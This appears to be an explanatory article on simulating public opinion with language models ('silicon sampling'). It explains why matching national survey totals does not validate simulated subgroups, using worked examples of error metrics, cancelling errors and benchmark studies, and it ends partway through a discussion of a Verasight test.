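# Why matching national survey results does not validate public opinion simulated by language models

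## How is public opinion simulated with a language model, and how is the result usually checked?

In silicon sampling, a researcher has a large language model answer survey questions in the role of many described people and treats the answers as if they came from a sample of the public. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. If a description of a 60-year-old churchgoer from Ohio is followed by a question about gun laws, the model continues with an answer such a person might plausibly give. Repeating this for a few thousand descriptions produces data that looks like the results of an opinion poll.

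Researchers compare the result with a benchmark survey, which asked real people the same questions. They usually compare one question at a time, using its marginal distribution, which is the share of the population giving each answer, considered separately from other questions. For the whole population, this is the national total that polls usually headline. Many users consider the simulation sound when its total is within a few points of the real one, but whether they should depends on how the simulation produced that total.

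### Building a silicon sample

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the term in *Out of One, Many* (2022), and their simulation of American voters is still a good example of the procedure. Their benchmark was the 2012, 2016 and 2020 editions of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. They took up to ten items from each respondent's record: race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the flag, and state of residence.

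They then turned each record into a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should answer as. Each prompt was a short first-person autobiography, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." It ended with the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for", and GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, gave the probability that each candidate's name would come next. Other researchers word the persona differently. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tried a biographical sentence, a demographic question with the answer already filled in, and an instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat.

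Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that most researchers put each question of a longer questionnaire in a separate query. A simulated person's answer on abortion is then connected to the same person's answer on taxes only through the persona. Kumagae and Kaneko instead include up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers in each new prompt.

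The last step is to add up the simulated answers. Pollsters give each real respondent a weight to correct for groups they reached too rarely or too often, and a simulated respondent can take the weight of the real person it is modeled on. The total for each answer is the sum of the weights of the simulated respondents who gave it.

Argyle and colleagues had a particular reason for borrowing their cast of characters from a survey. Write P(b) for the share of people with background b, and P(v | b) for the share of those people who give answer v. The national total is then

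P(v) = Σ P(v | b) × P(b), summed over all backgrounds b.

The people whose writing fills the internet are not a cross-section of the country, so a model trained on that writing has the wrong P(b). Silicon sampling replaces it with the mix of backgrounds in the benchmark survey. The other factor, P(v | b), still comes from the model, and the procedure does not correct errors in it. Argyle and colleagues made their method conditional on the model getting this factor right.

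### Three ways of getting an answer

Language models produce open-ended text, while most survey questions have a fixed set of options. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting fixed-option answers from a model, using 32 million simulated responses from ten models on four political surveys in the United States and Germany. It found no standard practice among researchers. Their methods differ mainly in whether they collect a single choice, probabilities or a list of percentages.

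The researcher can have the model choose a single option by restricting its output to the valid answers, for instance "Clinton", "Trump" and "Non-voter". The researcher then counts the simulated person as one full response for that option, as with a real respondent.

One way to get a simulated person's answer is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Before it produces each token (a word or a piece of one), a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The researcher takes the probabilities of the answer letters and rescales them to add up to one. If A has 0.62, B 0.30 and C 0.05, the rescaled answer is 64% A, 31% B and 5% C. A single query gives this whole distribution, and the simulated person adds 0.64 to the total for A, 0.31 to the total for B and 0.05 to the total for C.

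A researcher can prompt the model to state a distribution in words, with a percentage for every answer option, and use those percentages unchanged. Ahnert and colleagues collected a distribution for each simulated individual. Other researchers request one for an entire group.

A model's token probabilities, the percentages it states and the series of answers it writes out can disagree badly, even for the same question. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed this with a biased coin. They told models the coin's probability of heads and had them simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figure given, although the models could state it correctly and write out 30 flips in roughly the right proportion. On real survey questions, GPT-4's stated percentages differed from the human distribution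 by 0.229 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a total mismatch. Its token probabilities differed by 0.550, which is worse than the 0.363 that would result from splitting the answers equally among the options.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found the same gap more recently in *Speak vs. Know*. They had three models predict the opinions of particular groups on questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. So a good score for the stated percentages is no evidence about the answers the same model would give when playing respondents one by one.

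Ahnert and colleagues made a mixed recommendation, because restricting the model to one valid option worked best for predicting individuals, while having it state percentages worked best for reproducing the distribution within a group. They also tested how consistent the answers were when the options were presented differently, such as in reverse order. For the larger models, agreement was 0.74 with a restricted choice and 0.27 with simple token probabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers can therefore choose among many defensible set-ups, and Cummins (2025) showed in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* that just a few such choices can greatly change how well a silicon sample matches human data.

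### Scoring the match

In an invented example, a benchmark survey asks whether the government should raise, maintain or cut spending on public transport, and two silicon samples answer the same question.

| | Raise | Keep | Cut | Mean absolute error | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark survey | 50% | 25% | 25% | | | |
| Sample A | 60% | 15% | 25% | 6.7 points | 0.11 | 0.10 |
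| Sample B | 60% | 25% | 15% | 6.7 points | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Mean absolute error is the average gap in percentage points. With p for the real shares, q for the simulated ones and k for the number of options,

MAE = (1/k) × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

For sample A, the average gap is (10 + 10 + 0) / 3, or 6.7 points. Pollsters like this score because it is in the units they already use. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of humans, gives the score for each category of question, comparing 2,000 US adults with their simulated counterparts. Meister and colleagues use a similar score, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps instead of their average. It is 0.10 for both samples.

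Jensen-Shannon distance comes from information theory. It measures how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) ).

The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no answer in common. For sample A, the midpoint is 55%, 20% and 25%, the two sums are 0.0117 and 0.0131, and the square root of their average is 0.11. A gap of a given size adds more to the distance for a rare option than for a popular one.

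Neither score makes any use of the order of the options. Sample A has moved ten points from "keep" to "raise", and sample B has moved ten points all the way from "cut" to "raise", which is surely the worse mistake. Wasserstein distance registers the difference. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps. For options one step apart,

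W = Σ |Pⱼ − Qⱼ|, for j from 1 to k − 1,

where Pⱼ and Qⱼ are the running totals of the shares up to option j. Sample A scores |0.50 − 0.60| + |0.75 − 0.75| = 0.10, and sample B scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance for exactly that reason. They divided it by its largest possible value, k − 1, and subtracted the result from one to get an "alignment" score, which would be 0.95 for sample A and 0.90 for sample B. Liu and colleagues were still using the same formula in October 2026.

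All of these scores compare two marginal distributions. Researchers can compute the scores separately for women, Republicans or Mongolia, but they often report only an average over many questions for the whole population. Kumagae and Kaneko list two other kinds of check in the literature. One compares each simulated answer with the answer of the real person on whom the persona is based, and the other compares the correlations between questions.

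### Where the practice came from

Argyle and colleagues did not propose matching totals as the test. Their central concept was algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in various human groups. They set four criteria for it:

1. Readers cannot tell the generated responses from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
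2. Readers can infer the described person's main attributes from the responses ("backward continuity").
3. The responses follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. The responses show the same "underlying patterns of relationships between ideas, demographics, and behavior" as comparable human data ("pattern correspondence").

They set no numerical thresholds but wanted repeated support for each criterion across several data sources, measures and groups. GPT-3 did very well on the first criterion. Human judges read short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, and thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

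The national totals were less accurate than the paper's reputation might suggest. GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2% among ANES respondents. The authors considered these differences relatively small, but the six-point error in 2020 is a twelve-point error in the margin between the two candidates. They put more weight on the correlation between simulated and reported votes, which was high in nearly every group they examined, with the exception of pure independents.

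For the fourth criterion, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's ANES answers and predicted a twelfth. The associations between the predicted answer and each of the other eleven were close in strength to those in the human data, with an average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. This did test relationships between answers, but it was an easy test because one answer in every pair came from a human.

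Question-by-question scoring came from a different line of research. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know whose opinions language models express. They built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 polls from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, and compared the answers of nine models with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. They took token probabilities over the answer letters, set refusals aside and computed the alignment score, first without a persona and then with one. Without a persona, the models agreed with the public on most topics about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Adding personas improved the scores modestly. They described OpinionQA as a probe and warned against optimising models to score well on it.

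Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They put the questions to one model from Anthropic in three ways: as written, with the words "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", and in translation into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. They scored the similarity between the model's answers and each country's as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. When the questions were asked as written, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Translation hardly changed that. Naming a country moved the model's answers closer to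 that country's on average, but its answers to single questions could still be far off. When asked how someone from Russia would respond to a question about sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a 73.9% share, while about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer.

### Who uses simulated opinion in 2026

By October 2026, the field had "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers" (Recht, 2026, *Frontiers in Making up People*). The best-known startup is Aaru, which creates thousands of simulated people with attributes such as age, income and zip code. Its clients include EY, Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients...* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Aaru uses validation to win clients. A prospective client hands over an old survey, and Aaru reruns it blind and compares the outcome with the known result.

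Some simulated results reach the public as polling. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem. When 50+1, a site that collects polls, declined to include such results, it explained that the figure came from Aaru's simulated people. *AI polls are fake polls*, a post on Nate Silver's website, describes a firm that added 114 simulated respondents to 373 real ones. Political campaigns have begun to consider testing messages on simulated focus groups. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes tools ranging from personas that a chatbot invents on request to "digital twins", each built from one real person's data.

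Established firms are moving more slowly. Ipsos is building and testing panels of digital twins with Stanford University, and Qualtrics plans to launch a simulation platform in 2027, according to Research Live's *New Qualtrics platform will use digital twins to simulate experience*. Pew Research Center interviews only real people, according to its *Q&A* on the future of polling. It has run simulations as experiments, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that these were especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

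Gallup and the company Simile have turned long interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel into simulated respondents. Gallup may use them to pre-test questions or to model groups that are hard to reach, but not for its published estimates. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter write that the early results were close enough to human answers to justify continuing the research. Those results were distributions for the general population, and Gallup lists demographic subgroups among the checks for its next round of validation.

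## How can a correct national total hide wrong subgroups?

Because a national total is a weighted average of group results, it can be right when the numbers behind it are wrong. Suppose the population divides into groups that do not overlap, such as age bands or parties. Write w for a group's share of the population, μ for the share of its real members who support a policy, and ν for the share of its simulated members who do. The real total is the sum of w × μ over all groups, and the simulated total is the sum of w × ν, with the same shares if the personas come from the benchmark survey. Subtracting the real total from the simulated one gives

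national error = Σ w × (ν − μ) = Σ w × e,

where e is the subgroup error, the gap within one group. If some groups have positive errors and others negative ones, the sum can be zero.

Ecological inference is the attempt to work out how groups voted from the totals of the places where they live. With two groups, each place has one known total and two unknown group results. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) call the relation between them an "accounting identity" in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for the segregationist candidate George Wallace in 1968. County totals alone might suggest that Black voters supported him, since he did best in the North Carolina counties with the largest Black populations, but his support among white voters was highest where more Black people lived.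 Anyone who checks a silicon sample against a national total has even less information, because each question gives a single equation with as many unknowns as there are groups.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose that a group makes up 4% of the public and 80% of its members support a policy. A model estimates their support at 30%, turning a large majority in favor into a large majority against. This 50-point error lowers the national total by only 0.04 × 50 = 2 points. If the model also overstates support among the other 96% of the public by about 2.1 points, that raises the total by 0.96 × 2.1 ≈ 2 points, and the two errors cancel. Even without the second error, few users would notice that the total was 2 points off, because a real poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points.

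Errors in large groups can also cancel out. Suppose the public is split equally between two parties, and 70% of party A and 30% of party B favor a policy. The table compares this public with two simulations. The first exaggerates the difference between the parties. The second removes it, using numbers from an example in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026).

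| | Party A | Party B | National total | Variance within parties | Variance between parties | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Parties too far apart | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |
| Parties identical | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three totals are 50%. A campaign that relied on the first simulation would conclude that almost nobody in party B was open to the policy, although three in ten already support it. One that relied on the second would see no reason to treat the parties differently.

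A careful researcher might also check whether the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones. Variance measures this. If a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, the variance in a group with support p is p × (1 − p). The variance of the whole population splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages.

In the real public, the variance within each party is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Both party averages lie 0.20 from the national average, so the variance between parties is 0.20² = 0.04. In the first simulation, the variance within each party falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the variance between parties rises to 0.45² = 0.2025. Party accounts for 16% of the variance in the real public and 81% in the simulation, yet the total variance is 0.25 both times, because the variance of a yes-or-no answer depends only on the national total.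 On a question with more options, the marginal distribution also fixes the overall spread, so a researcher who has matched the distribution learns nothing more from matching the spread.

Errors in the mix of people can also cancel errors in their answers. In another example from Hou and Wang, two equal groups have 30% and 70% support, for a total of 50%. A simulation overestimates support by ten points in each group, giving 40% and 80%, but the less supportive group makes up 70% of its sample instead of 50%, so its total is 52%. Correcting the mix raises the total to 60%, much further from the true 50%.

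There is some evidence that real subgroup errors often do not cancel. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models state percentages for the whole US public and for twenty groups on 246 recent poll questions. A model's errors for a group tended to resemble its errors for the public, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.89. A wrong national total is therefore a real warning about the group estimates, though a correct total is weaker reassurance. If the relationship is roughly linear, correlations of this size imply that group errors would still be 46% to 73% of their usual size on questions where the national error is zero.

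### How large an error can stay hidden

The identity also gives an upper limit. Suppose the national error is ε points, in either direction, and the average error among everyone outside the group is at most r points. The error within a group of share w can then be as large as

(ε + (1 − w) × r) / w.

The table gives this limit for a national error of 2 points, which most users would accept.

| Group's share of the public | Limit if everyone else is exactly right | Limit if everyone else is off by 2 points |
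|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points | 6 points |
| 25% | 8 points | 14 points |
| 10% | 20 points | 38 points |
| 4% | 50 points | 98 points |
| 2% | 100 points | any error at all |

Support cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the true limit is sometimes lower. For a group with 80% support, the error cannot exceed 80 points. But even a perfect national total rules out few possible errors in the smallest groups. When ε is zero, the limit is r × (1 − w) / w, so for a group of 4%, each point of average error among everyone else can offset 24 points of error in the group.

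A national total is least likely to reveal errors about small groups because it weights each group's error by its share of the population. These groups may also have the largest errors. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that a model's errors in predicting groups' safety ratings grew as the groups became narrower, and *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) found that demographic personas could shift error onto underrepresented groups. The benchmark survey often does little to reveal these errors because it includes so few people from small groups. A survey of 1,000 people contains about 40 members of a group that makes up 4% of the public, and at 80% support, the margin of error for that group is about 12 points.

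### Why more simulated respondents do not help

In a real poll, a larger random sample gives a more accurate result. Simulated respondents are so cheap that a researcher can easily create a hundred thousand of them, but this reduces only one part of the error. Hou and Wang write the expected squared error of a simulated average as

σ² / M + b²,

where M is the number of independent simulated answers, σ² is their variance, and b is the difference between the average the model would produce in the long run and the real figure. A larger M shrinks the first term and leaves b unchanged.

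In their example, real support is 45% and the model's long-run average is 50%. A 95% confidence interval computed from 100 generated answers will contain the real figure 81.4% of the time. With 1,000 answers, that falls to 10.9%, because the interval has narrowed around the wrong number. This problem is harder to see when group errors cancel. In the example with the exaggerated parties, the model's long-run average is correct for the total but off by 25 points for each party. As the sample grows, the total settles on the correct 50% while the parties settle on 95% and 5%, and all three figures look equally precise.

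Combining different models does not help much either, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Bang and colleagues measured accuracy as the number of randomly chosen real people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. On 961 questions from older surveys, their best model was as accurate as a random sample of 23 people, and the best combination of all sixteen models was as accurate as a sample of 25. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

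### A test that needs no human data

In a real survey, the results for subgroups, weighted by size, always average to the result for the whole group, because the same respondents are counted in both. A language model has no respondents. It answers for "a woman" and for "a Black Protestant woman with a graduate degree" in separate queries, and nothing forces its answers for all the narrower groups of women to average to its answer for women. A researcher can therefore look for errors by checking whether they do.

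*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) calls this property structural consistency. It tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) on two questions from the 2020 ANES. One asked when the law should permit abortion, and the other asked what the government should do about unauthorized immigrants already in the country. It defined personas by up to four attributes (sex, race, education and religion). Using all four gave 395 personas that each matched at least one real respondent.

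For each persona, the researchers computed the probability the model gave to each answer. They first asked the question with no persona, then with sex alone, then added race, education and religion one at a time. At each level, they used the ANES weights to combine the personas into a distribution for the whole population. A consistent model would produce the same distribution at all five levels.

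On abortion, they were clearly different for all four models. With three attributes or fewer, the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that abortion should always be legal and the decision left to the woman. About half of the ANES respondents chose that option. With all four attributes, the models' most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which about 23% of respondents chose. Silicon sampling relies on detail to represent people, but the most detailed personas got the country's most common answer wrong.

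The inconsistency also affected broad groups. Li and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that an answer drawn from the model matches one drawn from a real member of the same group. For women on the abortion question, GPT-4 scored about 0.5 when the prompt specified only sex, and about 0.35 when the researchers built the result for women from the four-attribute personas.

On immigration, the distributions differed much less. This was not much of a success, because the models gave nearly the same answer for everybody, and identical answers produce the same total however the population is divided. Li and colleagues measured disagreement by the share of a group that does not choose its most common answer. That share was below 5% in about 30% of the real groups, but in almost all the groups simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas. On abortion, it was below 5% in 40% of the real groups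 and in 80% of those simulated by GPT-4 and the largest Llama, while the smaller Llamas' groups were no more uniform than the real ones. The real figures probably overstate agreement within groups, because the 6,475 respondents were divided into 395 groups, an average of 16 in each, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous.

These are old models and only two questions, but newer models also give answers that don't add up in a related task. *Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) asked models for the populations of 30 census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and separately for the populations of the smaller areas that make up each tract. The sums differed from the models' own tract figures by a median of 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7. Random variation between runs would explain a difference of only about 5% or 6%. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to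 reason made its answers more repeatable, but the sums matched the tract figures no better. Population counts are not opinions, but the task isolates the same fault, and the correct counts are certain to add up.

A failed test does not show which level is wrong. The detailed personas were worse on abortion, but Shah and colleagues cite work by Wolf and colleagues in which estimates built up from narrower groups often matched real data better than a direct estimate for the whole population. A bad method can also pass easily. Shah and colleagues estimated each tract's population by multiplying its area by the county's average population density. These estimates added up perfectly but had a median error of 62%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The simulation with the parties at 95% and 5% would also pass if the model answered 50% for the whole public.

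### Why simulated groups are so uniform

The "Das Man" of the title is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's name for the anonymous "they" in phrases like "they say". Li and colleagues think that a model with a persona prompt gives the opinion "they" would attribute to such a person, and they offer a mathematical reason, the accuracy-optimization hypothesis. Suppose a share p of a group holds a view and the model expresses it with probability q. The chance of matching a randomly chosen member is

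q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

When most of a group holds one view, a model that expresses that view more often is more likely to match a randomly chosen member, so the best strategy is to express it every time. If 60% of a group favor a policy, a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time matches a randomly chosen member in 52% of cases, while one that always answers "yes" matches in 60%. A model trained to match individual answers as often as possible would therefore never give the minority's answer, even if it could estimate the minority's size exactly.

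Their own results show that this measure can give a more accurate simulation a lower score. On abortion, with groups weighted by size, always giving each group's most common answer scores 0.56, while drawing answers from each group's real distribution scores 0.44. GPT-4 scored 0.49, so a simulation that perfectly matched every group's distribution would have scored lower than GPT-4.

The hypothesis is less convincing for the first stage of training, in which a model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text and scores best by matching the real proportions. The later training that turns the model into an assistant is a more likely cause. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw answers from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the total variation distance between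 that distribution and the answers. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a model from every stage, the distance rose from 0.236 before this later training to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after its three successive steps. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect in another family, Qwen2.5. Jang, Kim and Lee also gave GPT-4o the same persona and the same opinion question 50 times, and in 57% of cases it gave the same answer every time. In a similar result, *SimBench* (2025) found that models without the later training did better on questions that divide people, while models with it did better where people mostly agree.

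Li and colleagues suggest recovering some variety by asking about many narrower personas and combining the answers. On abortion, this made GPT-4's combined answers more varied. But the extra variation came from differences between personas, and the answers for most personas were still nearly unanimous. The method can therefore bring the overall spread closer to the real one without restoring the disagreement inside each group.

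## Can a model match a national poll without simulating anyone?

A computer program can match a poll on every question without simulating anyone. Kumagae and Kaneko built one to compare with language models. For each question, it draws an answer at random from the real marginal distribution, independently of its earlier draws. A hundred of these answers look like one person's completed questionnaire, but the "respondent" could be an atheist who goes to church every week. The totals are still correct, apart from sampling noise.

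Unlike that program, a language model may not need the results of the benchmark survey, because its training text includes many published polls and articles about them. If a model can roughly estimate national opinion from that text, a correct total is not evidence that its simulated people resemble real ones.

### Why a match is weak evidence

Passing a test supports a hypothesis only if the test would probably have failed had the hypothesis been false. Suppose that 50% of the public support a policy, and a benchmark survey interviews 1,000 people. A researcher accepts any silicon sample whose total is within 3 points of the survey's. In a faithful simulator, 1,000 simulated people answer as real people with their backgrounds would, so the result behaves like a second poll. The difference between two such polls has a standard error of

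√(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000) ≈ 2.2 points,

and the faithful simulator passes 82% of the time. The likelihood ratio compares this with the chance that something else would pass:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | faithful simulator) / P(pass | alternative).

| Alternative | Chance of passing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a percentage at random | 6% | 14 |
| Repeats one earlier poll of 1,000 people | 82% | 1 |
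| Repeats the average of many polls | 94% | 0.87 |

A match is good evidence that a model isn't guessing at random, but not that it's doing more than repeating published figures. Repeating the average of many polls produces a match even more often than faithful simulation does, because the average has almost no sampling error of its own.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts with even odds that a system is a faithful simulator rather than one that repeats polling averages should move to 0.87 to 1 after one match. After matches on ten unrelated questions, the odds would be about 0.25 to 1, so matching many totals does not help show that the system is a faithful simulator.

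A better test compares the model with a survey result that the published figures do not contain. If 70% of a particular group support the policy and nobody has published that number, a system that repeats the national 50% will miss by about 20 points. A faithful simulator will usually pass if the survey interviewed enough members of the group.

### One question in place of 500 people

A researcher can find out what the simulated people contribute by running the same model without them. In this no-persona query, the model estimates the percentage of the public that would choose each answer. The query requires no more human data than the simulation does, so any difference in accuracy comes from the personas. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses a related baseline, in which the model gets no information about any respondent.

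*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compared simulated people with a no-persona query on three sets of questions that allow more than one answer. Two sets came from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey, and covered media use and recent life events, such as getting married or visiting an emergency room. The third came from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, and let Germans choose up to two important issues.

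Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash) each played up to 500 people, described only by gender, age band, region and education. The simulated people ticked the options that applied to them and, in a separate query, gave a probability for each option. For the no-persona query, Doudkin averaged up to 20 replies from the same model.

Across the nine combinations of model and question set, the no-persona query missed the real percentages by an average of 6.27 points, while the simulated people's ticked answers missed by 12.39. The query was closer in all nine cases. With a single reply instead of 20, its average error was 6.45 points, and it was still closer in all nine. The ticked answers were inaccurate partly because the simulated people never ticked some common options.

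The simulated people did much better when they gave probabilities. Their average error was 5.34 points, and they beat the no-persona query in four of the nine cases. But on the German question, two models gave probabilities that added up to more than six answers per person, although the maximum was two. Before Doudkin scaled these probabilities down, the average error was 11.44 points.

The no-persona query is therefore not always the best way to estimate a total. But it is about as accurate as the best simulated panel, so a close match cannot show that the model simulated anyone.

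These three models are relatively cheap, but two stronger ones gave similar results on the life-events questions. The no-persona query was off by 2.6 points with Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.1 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Ticked answers were off by 9.0 and 9.5 points, respectively, and probabilities by 2.4 and 2.1.

Doudkin then used the raw survey data to calculate the life-events results for three groups that had no published table. The groups were Southern men with no education beyond high school, aged 18 to 29 and 30 to 44, and Southern women aged 65 or over with a four-year degree. Doudkin had Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini answer as members of each group, and used the published national percentages as the baseline for all three.

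| Method | Average error on national totals (points) | Average error on the three groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people tick answers | 12.39 | 13.05 |
| Simulated people give probabilities | 5.34 | 8.11 |
| No-persona query | 6.27 | 7.47 |
| Repeat the national table | 0 | 7.00 |

The national table had the lowest average error, even though it contains no information about any group. The simulated people were off by an average of 7.65 points, even with the better of the two answer formats chosen for each model and group. But in the six individual comparisons, the simulated people and the table each had the lower error three times.

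This test covered only three groups and two cheap models. Doudkin chose groups whose answers were far from the national ones, which should have put the national table at a disadvantage. In a follow-up with thirty groups, the table was off by 4.85 points, Haiku 4.5's probabilities by 6.08, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's by 5.09.

On media use, however, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra were more accurate than the table, with errors of 6.33 and 6.67 points against 7.57. So some models do add information about groups, and Doudkin reduced the models' errors further with a correction based on real answers from a few groups.

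Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels. The study tested none of the company's products, and its conclusion undermines the evidence that sellers of such panels usually offer.

More detailed personas do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a written narrative for each persona gave better results than demographics alone but did not beat a naive baseline.

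Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, hypothesize that personas help when people are divided on a question, because the model needs personal details to tell them apart. A model without a persona tends to give the majority's view. When nearly everyone agrees, that answer is already close to right, and personal details can only lead the model away from it. If this is correct, questions on which most people agree are especially poor tests of a simulation.

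### Describing opinion and simulating it

A model can do better without simulated people because stating a percentage and producing answers that add up to it are different abilities. Meister and colleagues call the difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They had models state percentages and also write out 30 individual answers, and defined the gap as

(error of the 30 answers / error of the stated percentages) − 1.

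The gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus, even though Opus stated the most accurate percentages of the five models. A model's knowledge of public opinion is therefore a poor guide to how well it can act as a sample of the public. Some of the gap is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an average total variation distance of 0.115 from it.

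Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers guess how various groups had answered. GPT-4's stated percentages were somewhat more accurate than the workers' guesses, with an average error of 0.204 compared with 0.250 on the same questions. But a good guess about how a group answered is not a survey of that group, whether it comes from a person or a model.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) connects the gap to the training that turns a model into an assistant. The study compared three models from before this training with their finished versions, using 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In one task, the model stated the percentage for each of four options. In the other, it answered in its own words as an interviewee, and a second model matched each reply to an option.

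For the largest pair, two versions of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, the training improved the stated percentages but made the simulated answers much worse:

| | Error of stated percentages | Error of simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| After assistant training | 0.185 | 0.427 |

Splitting the answers equally among the four options would have given an error of 0.271, so the finished model's simulated public was much less accurate than a guess that used no information about opinion. Yet the same model could describe the public fairly well. In the other two pairs, the simulated answers also got worse, while the stated percentages improved in one pair and hardly changed in the other.

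Claude Opus 4.6 stated the most accurate percentages, with an error of 0.142. Grief-Albert and colleagues could not test whether the most advanced models show the same trade-off, because their developers do not release versions from before assistant training.

### Familiar polls and new questions

A model could state national figures because it has memorized a particular survey, or because it has a general idea of what people think. Doudkin tested for memorization by naming each survey and asking three models for its published results. When the models were allowed to reply "unknown", they gave no figures in any of 180 attempts. When Doudkin insisted on a best recollection, two models complied, and their estimates were 0.5 and 1.6 points more accurate than the ones they gave without the survey's name.

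The models were not reproducing the survey's tables from memory, though. In the real survey, 3.9% of people had been victims of a crime. The models estimated 8.4% without the survey's name and 10.1% with it. They seem more likely to have learned roughly what the figures are than to have memorized them, but either can produce a match without simulating people.

If this general idea comes from past polls, it should be most accurate on questions that pollsters ask often. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found this pattern in a test for Verasight. Verasight sells human surveys, so it benefits if simulations fail, but the researchers tried to build the strongest simulation they could.

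They took 1,000 people from census data and used data from about 15,000 real Verasight respondents to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, personal finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in the congressional election and 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump. These errors are close to what a second real poll of 1,000 people would produce.

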